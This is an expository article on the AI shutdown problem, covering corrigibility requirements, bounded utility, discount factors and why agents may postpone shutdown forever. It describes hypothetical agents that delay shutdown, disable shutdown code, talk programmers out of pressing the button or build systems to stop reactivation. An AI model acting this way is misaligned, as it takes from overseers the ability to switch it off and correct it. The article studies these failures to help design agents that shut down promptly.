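# Shrinking utility over time to make an AI agent shut down promptly

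## What the agent is asked to do, and how its utility is defined

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when people tell it to, leaves them free to decide whether to tell it, and does useful work the rest of the time. Most research on it is about what preferences an agent would need to behave this way.

Part of the problem is that an agent that values being off may still get slightly more utility by switching off one step later, and the same may be true at the next step. One proposed remedy is to multiply all of the agent's utility by a factor that falls with each step, so that the agent loses some utility by waiting. No single paper seems to have introduced the proposal. Versions of it appear in informal discussions of AI safety, and it uses standard mathematics.

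### Expected utility, the shutdown action and the shutdown command

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better by the agent's standard. The agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast road or a slow one. The fast road has a 0.9 chance of a delivery worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of a lost parcel worth 0, while the slow road has a certain delivery worth 8. The expected utility is 9 for the fast road and 8 for the slow one, so the robot takes the fast road.

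Saying that such a machine "wants" something is shorthand. Thornley (2024) suggests in *The shutdown problem* that anyone who dislikes the word can read it as "acts like it wants" without changing the argument.

The agent can take a shutdown action, which switches it off. It should do so after a human signal called the shutdown command. Most authors picture a button, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, refers more generally to a shutdown request, which people might make by pressing a button or in some other way.

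In a simple machine, the command can cause the shutdown directly, so the designers don't have to consider preferences. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, grant that this is straightforward to program. They worry about an agent capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of using the button, or building other machines without a button. Whether that agent shuts down depends on what its utility function ranks highest after the command arrives.

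Even the shutdown action needs a careful definition. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, presented in 2026, considers an agent whose main goal is to be off. If the goal is specified as pressing the off-switch, the agent might find a way to press it and keep running. If it is specified only as being off, the agent might do something destructive to achieve it. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the agent's goal is to shut itself down by pressing the switch.

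### The 2015 construction

The shutdown problem, which Thornley and Thorstad each formulate in their own way, goes back to Soares and colleagues, who also built a small formal model of it. They call an agent that cooperates with correction "corrigible", and they treat shutdown as the crudest form of correction, useful because it is simple enough to analyse.

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Then the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, and at least one of its options counts as shutting down.

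Two utility functions go into the model. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want done, and they don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility function, U_S, ranks shutting down above everything else. In its simplest form it has only two values, a high one if the agent's last action is a shutdown and a low one if it is anything else. A rule joins them:

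- if no one has pressed the button, U = U_N;
- if someone has pressed it, U = U_S.

Suppose a factory robot's last action is either to weld another door, worth 5 on the normal function, or to switch off, worth 0. If nobody presses the shutdown button, it welds. After a press, the 5 no longer counts. If the shutdown function gives 1 for switching off and 0 for welding, the robot switches off. It would also switch off if those values were 1,000 and 999, because only their order affects the last action. Their size does matter when the robot chooses its first action, because a badly chosen value gives it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

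Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the combined function:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to stop people from pressing it.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successor agents (systems that may go on acting after the agent has shut down) only so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
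5. In every other respect, it leaves the agent maximising the normal utility function.

They knew of no function that met all five. Nine years later, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem.

Nothing on the list concerns speed. The 2015 model couldn't include a speed requirement, because the agent takes only one action after the button is pressed, and it either shuts down with that action or never does. The setting of Thornley's first theorem also leaves out delay, by stipulating that the agent shuts down immediately in any state where someone has pressed the button. Both choices are sensible for studying whether an agent will interfere with a button, but they mean that an agent could satisfy the first requirement, read literally, by shutting down next year.

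Some definitions allow an agent to delay shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses one that permits an agent to resist shutdown for a while, provided it shuts down later, and acknowledges this as a weakness. Conitzer considers delay itself a danger because people may not like what the agent does in the meantime. For instance, it might make large changes to the world to ensure that its eventual shutdown succeeds.

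So prompt shutdown has to be defined as taking the shutdown action within a stated number of steps after the command. The designer has to choose that number, and it won't always be one, because some delay can be good behaviour. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is halfway through putting up a building when the signal comes. If it drops control of its heavy machinery at once, it may injure people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

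### What the shutdown utility function has to pick out

The two-valued function above assumes that someone has already specified which actions count as a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic. *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that cares only about being off. Such an agent might first build a second system to ensure that no one ever turns the agent back on, and that system could consume any amount of matter. The function therefore has to pick out switching off without doing anything else.

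The utility function also has to make some option best. According to Arbital, giving all outcomes after the command the same utility, so that the agent is indifferent between them, would not work because a maximiser with no best option has no defined behaviour. Processes already under way might carry on, harmfully or not.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) are more optimistic in *Shutdown seeking AI*. They propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers that people remove once the agent has done its tasks. They count it as an advantage that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives. The two views are compatible, since "be off" may well be easier to write down than "do what people value" and still be hard to write down safely. Shrinking utility over time doesn't help with this difficulty, because multiplying a badly specified shutdown function by a falling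 factor leaves it badly specified. The analysis of timing therefore covers only when the agent takes the shutdown action, and it has to assume that the action is safe.

### Why designers put a ceiling on utility

A bounded utility function has values that always stay between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. Bounded utility is attractive for shutdown because an upper limit lets one payoff outweigh all the others combined.

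Suppose that after the shutdown command, the agent can gain a total utility of between 0 and 1 by continuing to run, and gets 100 for shutting down. Giving up all its other gains then lowers its utility by at most 1, while raising its probability of shutting down by one percentage point adds 1 to its expected utility. So the agent will give up everything else to raise that probability by more than one percentage point.

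Without the ceiling, no reward for shutdown is large enough to beat every alternative. If the reward is 100, a one-in-five chance of an outcome worth 1,000 beats it, because that chance has an expected utility of 200. Even a reward of a million will lose to a chance at some larger prize, if the utility function has no upper limit and the agent thinks the prize possible. Without the floor, a small chance of an unlimited loss from shutting down could likewise outweigh any reward for it.

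In their 2015 model, Soares and colleagues consider setting the high value of the shutdown function equal to the most that the normal function could yield if no one pressed the button. This is meant to remove the agent's reasons to cause or prevent a button press. The maximum exists because their agent has finitely many actions and makes finitely many observations. An agent that runs indefinitely may have no such maximum unless its designers impose a bound.

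### The discount factor

A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies utility for each step of delay. A payoff due in t steps counts for γ to the power t of its face value. Small differences in γ matter a great deal over long stretches:

| γ | after 1 step | after 10 steps | after 100 steps | after 1,000 steps | steps until value halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
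| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.000043 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | about 693 |

A step can be a millisecond or a day, so a value of γ means little until the designer sets the length of a step.

Discounting is ordinary practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, and work on shutdown has already used it that way. The 2015 utility function assigns a single score to the agent's whole history. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates the five requirements but uses an agent whose utility is a sum of rewards, one for each step, each discounted by γ according to how late it comes.

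Without discounting, the total reward can grow without limit even when the reward per step is bounded, as it does for an agent that earns 1 at every step forever. With discounting, that agent's total is 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Shrinking the whole utility function means applying γ to everything the agent values, including its ordinary work. If the designers discounted only the reward for shutdown, that reward would shrink at every step while the work kept its full value, so the agent would have less and less reason to shut down.

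Under ordinary expected utility, as Soares and colleagues note, a designer can multiply all the utilities by a positive constant, or add a constant to them all, without changing the agent's preferences. When utility shrinks by a factor γ at each step, multiplying is still safe, but adding a constant can change what the agent prefers. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the agent chooses between a payoff of 1 now and a payoff of 2 one step later. The later payoff counts for 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent waits. If the designer adds 10 to both payoffs, the choice is between 11 now and 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 later, so the agent acts at once. Where the designer puts zero therefore affects how the agent trades off time, so anyone making a claim about shrinking utility has to state what zero stands for.

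### Two payoff rules

When several steps can follow the command, the two-valued shutdown function assigns the same utility to shutting down at the first step as at the thousandth. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either, and the designers need to specify a utility for each possible shutdown time. Let t be the number of steps since the agent could first obey the command, so that t = 0 at that step. Counting from an earlier step would multiply the utilities of all the later options by the same number, which would not change the agent's choice among them.

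Under the first rule the agent is paid at shutdown. It receives V(t) if it shuts down at step t, and 0 if it never does. V stays between a floor m and a ceiling M. It can vary with t because the situation the agent leaves behind can vary: on the building site, a shutdown after the cranes have come to rest is better than one before. Where m is above zero, shutting down at any step beats never shutting down. With shrinking, the payoff for stopping at step t becomes

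γᵗ × V(t).

If V(3) is 8 and γ is 0.9, stopping at step 3 is worth 0.729 × 8, or about 5.8.

The second rule pays the agent while it is running. It earns r for each step it runs and a separate sum S when it shuts down. Without shrinking, stopping at step t yields t × r + S. With shrinking it yields

r × (1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ) + γᵗ × S,

where the first term adds up the discounted earnings from the steps before shutdown. An agent that never stops collects r/(1 − γ) and no S. With r = 1, S = 20 and γ = 0.9, stopping at step 3 is worth 2.71 from running and 14.58 from shutting down, about 17.3 in all.

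The earnings r can be negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an earlier construction in which every state has a bounded negative reward except the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. An optimal agent that knows its environment heads for the shutdown state because it receives a negative reward everywhere else. It doesn't wait for a command, so a designer who wants useful work from it first would have to introduce the negative rewards only after the command arrives.

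Under one rule, the agent gets nothing until it stops, so running is valuable to it only to the extent that it improves the final payoff. Under the other, the agent receives utility for as long as it runs and gives that up by stopping. In both cases, the question is whether the agent's best time to stop falls within the number of steps that counts as prompt if the designers multiply all utility by γ at every step.

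## Why the agent can keep putting shutdown off

For some payoffs, an agent has no best time to stop. In other cases, it may have a good time to stop but let it pass, either because it wrongly expects its later self to shut down or because its preferences change as that time approaches. An observer would see the agent stay on in every case, but the causes need different fixes, and shrinking utility affects each one differently.

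### No best time to stop

Take an agent that receives its utility only when it shuts down, and suppose that

V(t) = 1 − 2^−(t+1).

On a building site, V(t) could be the probability that the agent leaves the site safe. Each further step of lowering cranes and securing loads would halve the remaining risk. If the agent never shuts down, its utility is 0.

| shut down at step | utility | gain from waiting one more step |
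|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 |
| 10 | 0.99951 | 0.00024 |
| never | 0 | |

At step 0, the agent can get 0.5 by shutting down immediately or 0.75 by shutting down at the next step, so it waits. At step 1, the choice is between 0.75 and 0.875, so it waits again. The gain from waiting at step t is 2^−(t+2), which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so shutting down one step later is always better. An agent that keeps waiting for this reason never shuts down and gets 0, the worst possible outcome.

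Utility is bounded by 1, but the agent can still keep delaying shutdown because no stopping time reaches that bound. A finite set of options always has a best member, but an infinite set of stopping times can have an upper limit on payoff that none of them reaches. If the site instead became as safe as possible at step 2, and V stayed at 0.875 from then on, stopping at step 2 would be optimal, as would stopping at any later step.

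A bigger reward for shutdown doesn't make the agent shut down promptly either. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 100 for shutting down and at most 1 for running, earns 0.5 in the first step, 0.25 in the second, and so on. Shutting down at once yields 100, after one step 100.5, and after two steps 100.75, while never shutting down yields at most 1. A later shutdown gives the agent both the reward and more earnings. Raising the reward to a million adds the same amount to the total for every stopping time, so the agent still prefers to stop later.

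The problem is worse without a ceiling on utility. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, while maintaining it uses up a fixed amount of utility. Tapping it later always looks better, so the agent maintains it forever and never taps it. Shrinking utility over time wouldn't necessarily fix this, because with γ = 0.9 a doubling payoff still grows by a factor of 1.8 per step after discounting. A ceiling prevents such growth from continuing indefinitely, so it matters to the proposed remedy even though it doesn't solve the problem by itself.

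A real computer would eventually round off the gains from waiting. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 1 − 2^−(t+1) rounds to exactly 1 from about step 53. After that, the agent calculates the same value for stopping and waiting, so its behaviour depends on how the programmers told it to break ties. It runs forever if ties favour carrying on, but if they favour stopping, it stops at a step determined by rounding error.

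### Ever-better wine and binding commitments

Philosophers knew this difficulty before anyone applied it to shutdown. In 1983 John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine that "continues to get better forever" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). He asked when to drink it. Any evening is too early, but never drinking the wine wastes it.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses six puzzles about decisions that involve infinity. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve eat as many as she likes, but she must leave Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, she is better off eating any given slice, because one slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she decides about each slice this way, she eats them all and has to leave Eden.

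They defend ordinary decision theory by arguing that the disaster happens only to agents who can't bind themselves, meaning agents who can't make choices now that their later selves can't undo. An Eve who could bind herself would settle on some large finite number of slices, so they conclude that the disaster doesn't count against the decision rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

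A strict maximiser can't commit in advance to a shutdown date, because a later date is always worth more. Committing at step 0 to shut down at step 9 is worth 0.9990, which is close to the ceiling, but committing to step 10 is worth more, and step 11 more still. To choose a date, the agent would need an extra rule, such as accepting the first date whose value is within 0.001 of the ceiling, and it would then no longer be a strict maximiser.

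The agent also has to keep its commitment when it reaches step 9. If it replans at every step, it will compare 0.9990 for stopping with 0.9995 for waiting, and wait. Its earlier choice binds it only if something in the hardware or the decision procedure prevents it from reconsidering.

The replanning agent still has a problem if, at each step, it correctly predicts what it will do at all later steps. If it will never stop later, it should stop now, because any payoff beats 0. If it will stop later, it should wait, because the later payoff is higher. So it should stop at a given step exactly when it won't stop at any step after that. No pattern of behaviour fits this rule, so the agent can't both predict its behaviour correctly and follow its preferences. Suppose it would stop at step 5. Then it wouldn't stop at step 6 or any later step, but if it won't stop after step 6, the rule requires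 it to stop at step 6. If it would never stop, the rule requires it to stop at step 0.

If the agent shuts down with a fixed probability p at each step, it will almost surely shut down eventually, and its expected utility is 1/(1 + p). That gives about 0.67 for p = 0.5, 0.91 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01. Expected utility rises as p shrinks but drops to 0 at p = 0, so the agent has no best p to choose. If faults or random exploration gave the agent a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it would shut down eventually but not promptly, running for an average of 99 steps after the command.

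### Trusting a later self to do it

The two-valued shutdown function from the 2015 model gives the same utility to shutting down at any step, so the agent gains no utility by waiting. But it creates the conditions for a different kind of postponement. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) study this problem in agents that reason about their own future behaviour.

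The agent in the example has the goal of pressing a certain button and doesn't care when. Pressing this button represents taking the shutdown action, and it is a different button from the one people use to send a shutdown command. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same situation at the next step with the same program.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument showing that the button will eventually be pressed even if it doesn't press it then. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent concludes that waiting is fine. It repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button.

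Unlike the wine case, this case has a best action. Pressing at once yields 1, the most the agent can get. Waiting also appears to yield 1 but actually yields 0. The agent goes wrong because it has a false belief about what it will do later, not because its preferences are flawed.

Fallenstein and Soares make the reasoning precise with an agent that has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a formal proof that the alternative does at least as well as the default. Let the default be pressing and the suggestion be waiting. The proof then goes like this:

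1. At the next step the default is again to press, which is worth 1.
2. The agent will depart from that default only if it has a proof that the departure is worth at least as much.
3. Whatever it can prove is true.
4. So the next step is worth at least 1, and waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

The problem is line 3, where the agent trusts its own proofs. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, limits how far a formal system can support that trust. If the system can prove that a claim is true whenever it is provable, then it can prove the claim itself. An agent that assumes line 3 for every claim in its own proof system can therefore prove anything, including that waiting is fine.

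If the agent relies on standard set theory, without the extra assumption, it can't complete the argument, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. The same limitation prevents it from approving a successor agent that reasons the way it does, or even an obviously safe change to its own code. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and point out that it also keeps the agent from procrastinating. A good solution would remove the obstacle without bringing the procrastination back.

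One partial solution they discuss uses a series of proof systems arranged in levels. The bottom level is standard set theory, and each higher level adds an axiom that everything provable one level down is true. An agent at level seven can hand the job to a version of itself at level six, and so on down. This limits the postponement to seven handovers, but it also limits the agent to seven rewrites of itself, and they don't find it satisfying.

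An endless chain of systems, each proving the next one sound, would avoid that limit. But Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showing that if such a chain exists, its systems are true only in "nonstandard" versions of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a system could prove that the button is pressed at some numbered step, even though it isn't pressed at step 0, 1, 2 or any other step a machine could reach.

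Fallenstein and Soares therefore restrict the trust to claims that some checkable condition holds at every step, for example that the AI hasn't destroyed the world by that step. An endless chain of sound systems can support trust in such claims. "The press will happen eventually" isn't such a claim, because no finite amount of waiting could refute it, so the restricted trust doesn't support the bad argument.

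To compare two plans, the agent has to compare their total utilities over an infinite future, which it can't always do step by step. Fallenstein and Soares make this possible by giving each step a utility between 0 and 1 and a discount factor, with the discount factors adding up to a finite sum. After any number of steps, the agent then knows the most that the remaining future could contribute. With γ = 0.9, everything from step 100 onwards can add at most 0.00027. They only sketch this construction and regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

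Shrinking utility also has a more direct effect in the button case. If a press at step t is worth γᵗ, then pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, whatever the agent does later. The agent therefore no longer needs to decide how far to trust its later self. If its proof system is sound, it can't prove that waiting is at least as good, because that is false. But shrinking utility can't repair an inconsistent proof system, which can prove that 0.9 is more than 1. And if waiting raises the utility of pressing by more than the discount lowers it, the agent again has a reason to delay.

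No machine runs forever, and the paradox disappears on a machine with a known last step. At that step the agent can't leave the job to a later self, so it presses the button, and at every earlier step it was right to expect that it would. But most of the design problem remains, because the agent still waits until the last possible moment. A machine with a million steps of battery left might use nearly all of them before switching itself off.

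It is less clear whether real systems would reason like this, since few would decide by searching for formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the informal version of the reasoning only requires the agent to trust its later self enough. They also cite a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs and runs into almost the same paradox. This suggests the paradox is more than an artefact of formal logic, although the evidence still comes from mathematical models.

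### Discounting that changes the agent's mind

An agent can also have a best time to act, predict the consequences correctly, and still change its mind when that time arrives. An agent is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example of inconsistency. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they choose $100 that day over $110 the next.

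Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. It multiplies a payoff that is j steps away by

1/(1 + κj),

where κ (kappa) is a positive number that sets how steeply value falls with delay. With κ = 1 and steps of a day, the distant $100 counts for 100/31, or 3.23, and the distant $110 for 110/32, or 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the day comes, the $100 counts in full and the $110 counts for 55. The drop from today to tomorrow is steep, while the drop from day 30 to day 31 is slight.

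Under geometric discounting, which uses a constant discount factor, the preference between two rewards doesn't change as the choice gets closer. If γ is 0.95 per day, $110 received a day later counts as $104.50 relative to the earlier $100, whether the choice is a month away or immediate.

Lattimore and Hutter prove which ways of discounting are time-consistent. Suppose the agent weights future steps with one list of numbers today and another tomorrow. It is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a constant multiple of the original over the remaining steps. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan. If the weights depend only on how far away a payoff is, each extra step of delay must reduce its value by the same proportion. Only geometric discounting does this, a result that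 goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

Designers have other time-consistent options if they tie the weights to particular dates instead of to delays. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on general reinforcement learning, defines time-consistent discounting this way, using one fixed sequence of weights with a finite sum. It extends its results to sequences that fall faster than geometric ones.

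### How present bias leads to endless delay

Economists often use a simpler model than the hyperbolic one. The agent discounts by a constant factor per step and also multiplies everything after the present by a further number below 1. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, call the extra weight on the present "present bias" and illustrate it with a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off posting a parcel day after day.

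In this version of Akerlof's parcel example, posting the parcel takes a one-off effort, and each day of delay is a small loss because nobody can use the contents. Suppose the effort counts as 10, a day's delay counts as a loss of 1, and the sender gives today's effort and losses 1.2 times the weight of later ones. Posting today instead of tomorrow adds 2 to the felt effort and avoids a loss of 1, so tomorrow looks better. The same comparison holds each day, so the sender posts the parcel on the last permitted day, or never if there isn't one. Akerlof finally sent his own parcel when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

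The same thing can happen with shutdown. Suppose switching off gives the agent a utility of −1 now, because it abandons its current work, and 1.5 one step later, when the benefits of a safe shutdown arrive. With γ = 0.9 and no present bias, shutting down now is worth −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35. Waiting one step makes it worth 0.9 times that, or 0.315, so the agent shuts down at once.

If everything after the present step counts for half as much, acting now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 1.35 = −0.325, because the immediate loss still counts in full and only the benefit is halved. Waiting until the next step to act halves both the loss and the benefit, so that plan is worth 0.5 × 0.315 = 0.1575.

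| | shut down now | shut down next step |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| γ = 0.9, everything later halved | −0.325 | 0.1575 |

So the agent plans to shut down at the next step. When that step becomes the present, the numbers in the bottom row apply again, and the agent puts shutdown off once more. It loses some utility with each delay, but it keeps delaying because shutting down at the next step always looks better than shutting down now.

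A much weaker bias than halving the future would also make the agent postpone shutdown. In this example, any extra factor below about 0.966 is enough, because waiting a step loses only 0.035 in undistorted utility, and slightly overweighting the immediate disutility of shutting down outweighs that. Lattimore and Hutter prove that when discounting is nearly time-consistent, meaning the weights barely change from one step to the next, the agent's total loss by its original standard stays small. Rounding errors in γ therefore can't do the agent much harm. But the theorem limits only the agent's loss of utility, and an agent can lose very little utility by never shutting down if shutdown was worth little to it.

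So far the agent has been naive, meaning it expects to carry out its plans. An agent that foresaw its own delays might do better. If the extra factor is 0.8, shutting down now is worth 0.08, which is better than never shutting down, so the agent shuts down now unless it expects to do so fairly soon anyway. This limits the delay to at most 11 steps. If the factor is 0.5, foresight doesn't help, because shutting down now is worth −0.325 and never shutting down is worth 0. That agent would prefer to be forced to shut down at the next step, but without something to force it, it stays on. Lattimore and Hutter analyse such cases as a game in which the agent at each step is a different player.

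### A planning window that moves with the agent

An agent can also be inconsistent without present bias. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. It can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows as it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, always staying below 1. At the first step, the agent plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step, it sees that it could get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again, and it continues this way forever without collecting anything.

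With these payoffs, an agent that doesn't discount at all has no best time to stop, just as with the ever-better wine. The agent with the two-step window always finds it best to collect at the next step, so it keeps postponing and never collects. An agent that cares about everything up to a fixed date, and nothing after it, waits until the last step before that date and then collects. It follows through because the date stays fixed, whereas the two-step window moves forward with the agent. With constant γ, some finite waiting time is best. For γ = 0.9, the agent waits two steps and then collects.

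Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom get into serious trouble by putting things off, presumably because few games have rewards that keep improving with delay. Shutdown does have such a reward if every step of preparation improves its payoff.

### The 2017 experiment

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. They used AIXIjs, a browser-based simulation platform, and an agent that knew the exact rules of its environment, so mistakes in learning couldn't explain what it did. The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

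At every step, the agent could either take an immediate reward of 4 or move along a path that gave no reward for five steps and a reward of 1,000 on the sixth. Taking the immediate reward sent it back to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path collected 33,000, and one that always took the immediate reward collected 792.

The researchers tested geometric discounting with values of γ from 0.1 to 1.0. The agent took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and followed the path when it was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because their values were close and the sampling was imprecise. The researchers counted a step as inconsistent if the agent's action differed from the one it had planned a step earlier, and they found no inconsistent steps under geometric discounting.

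Of the values of κ tested for hyperbolic discounting, from 1.0 to 3.0, only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, and there all 200 were inconsistent. At each step the agent planned to take the immediate reward once more and then follow the path to the reward of 1,000. At the next step it made the same plan again. It ended with 792, although it had planned throughout to go after the larger reward.

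The value 1.8 deserves little weight. Lamont and colleagues list it under two different plans. They also report that the agent became more far-sighted as κ increased, but in their printed formula a larger κ makes it more short-sighted. By that formula, with κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth about 100 and taking one more small reward first is worth about 89, so the agent should have set off. Waiting would be worth more only if κ were about 8 or higher. Their program may have used a different version of the formula, or the sampling may have given the agent inaccurate estimates. The experiment shows a working planner postponing a better option at every step, but it doesn't establish the discount rate at which that begins.

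Another experiment used power discounting, which ties the weights to the agent's age so that it becomes more far-sighted as it gets older. This method is time-consistent, and the agent showed no inconsistent steps. Even so, it took only the small rewards for about the first 100 steps, then began to collect the large one now and then, and followed the path constantly only towards the end of the run. An agent can stick to its plans perfectly and still leave the important action until very late.

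## How shrinking utility sets a time to stop

With a constant discount factor, the agent gives up a fixed share of its payoff for every step it waits. On the building site, each step of preparation improves the payoff by less than the one before. Eventually the loss from waiting exceeds the improvement, and the agent does best to shut down. But if the agent earns utility while it runs, or if shutting down has negative utility, the same discount factor can leave it running forever.

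### When the agent gets its utility at shutdown

Suppose the agent has reached step t and receives utility only when it shuts down. Measured from that step, shutting down now is worth V(t), and waiting one more step before shutting down is worth γ × V(t+1). Waiting one step therefore pays only if

V(t+1)/V(t) > 1/γ.

To justify a one-step delay, the payoff has to grow by more than 11.1% in that step if γ = 0.9, or by more than 1.01% if γ = 0.99.

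The building-site payoff, V(t) = 1 − 2^−(t+1), grows by 50% in the first step, then by 16.7%, 7.1%, 3.3%, 1.6% and 0.8%. An agent with γ = 0.9 shuts down at step 2, because another step would add only 7.1%. An agent with γ = 0.99 shuts down at step 5. If γ is below 2/3, the payoff would have to grow by more than 50% to justify waiting, so the agent shuts down at once.

| shut down at step | chance of a safe site | utility with γ = 0.6 | utility with γ = 0.9 | utility with γ = 0.99 |
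|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.315 | 0.709 | 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.203 | 0.683 | 0.910 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.126 | 0.636 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 0.077 | 0.581 | 0.936 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.046 | 0.527 | 0.934 |
| never | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With discounting, each utility column has a highest value, which the undiscounted payoff lacked. The agent also keeps to its plan when it replans, because a constant discount factor, unlike hyperbolic discounting, is time-consistent. Because there is a best time to stop, the agent can correctly predict its own behaviour without contradicting its preferences.

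A faster shutdown is less safe here. The agent with γ = 0.6 leaves at once, with a 50% chance that the site is dangerous, while the agent with γ = 0.99 takes five steps and reduces that risk to 1.6%. The designer's choice of γ determines how much improvement justifies a step of delay.

*Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (Dohmen and Trivedi, 2023) points out that discounting by a constant factor γ is mathematically equivalent to a constant chance, at every step, that the process ends. An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if it had a 1% chance per step of losing a payoff it hasn't yet collected, but it doesn't have to believe in any such danger. This is useful because an agent that believed in a real danger might try to remove it and then take its time. Safety measures wouldn't reduce the discount, because it is part of the agent's own utility function.

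*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of stopping, includes a problem of this kind in which a burglar accumulates loot and has a chance γ of getting away with each burglary. If every haul is positive, the best rule is to retire once the loot reaches γ/(1 − γ) times the average haul. With a 90% chance of escape, that is nine average hauls. The burglar stops even though the loot has no ceiling, because each new haul adds a smaller percentage to the total.

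### A limit on the delay

In the burglar and building site examples, the payoffs follow a simple formula. A designer may know much less about the real payoffs, but knowing that shutting down is always worth at least m and at most M, with m above zero, is enough to limit the delay.

1. Shutting down at step 0 is worth at least m.
2. Shutting down at step t is worth at most γᵗ × M.
3. If γᵗ × M is less than m, shutting down at step t is worse than shutting down at once.
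4. So the best time to stop satisfies γᵗ × M ≥ m, which means that

t ≤ ln(M/m) / ln(1/γ).

Only finitely many steps fall within this limit, so one of them must be best. Rounded down to whole steps, the limits are:

| M/m | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 10 | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 687 | 6,904 |

The logarithm helps the designer a lot because it makes the limit grow slowly. If the best shutdown is a thousand times as valuable as the worst, instead of twice as valuable, the limit is only about ten times longer. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 also makes the limit about ten times longer.

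For the building site, M/m is 2, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is 68 steps, although the agent stops at step 5. The limit is longer because it has to cover every payoff between m and M, including one that stays at m for 68 steps and then doubles. With that payoff the agent waits all 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ × 2 is about 1.01, slightly more than the 1 it would get by shutting down at the start. If the doubling came one step later, the agent would shut down at once.

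The limit on the agent's delay depends on the ceiling on its payoff. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose payoff doubles at every step, as in Casper's reservoir example, never stops. A single large increase can also cause a long delay. At the same γ, if the payoff for shutting down now is 1 and a payoff of 100,000 becomes available after 100 steps, the later payoff is worth about 2.7 now, so the agent waits for it.

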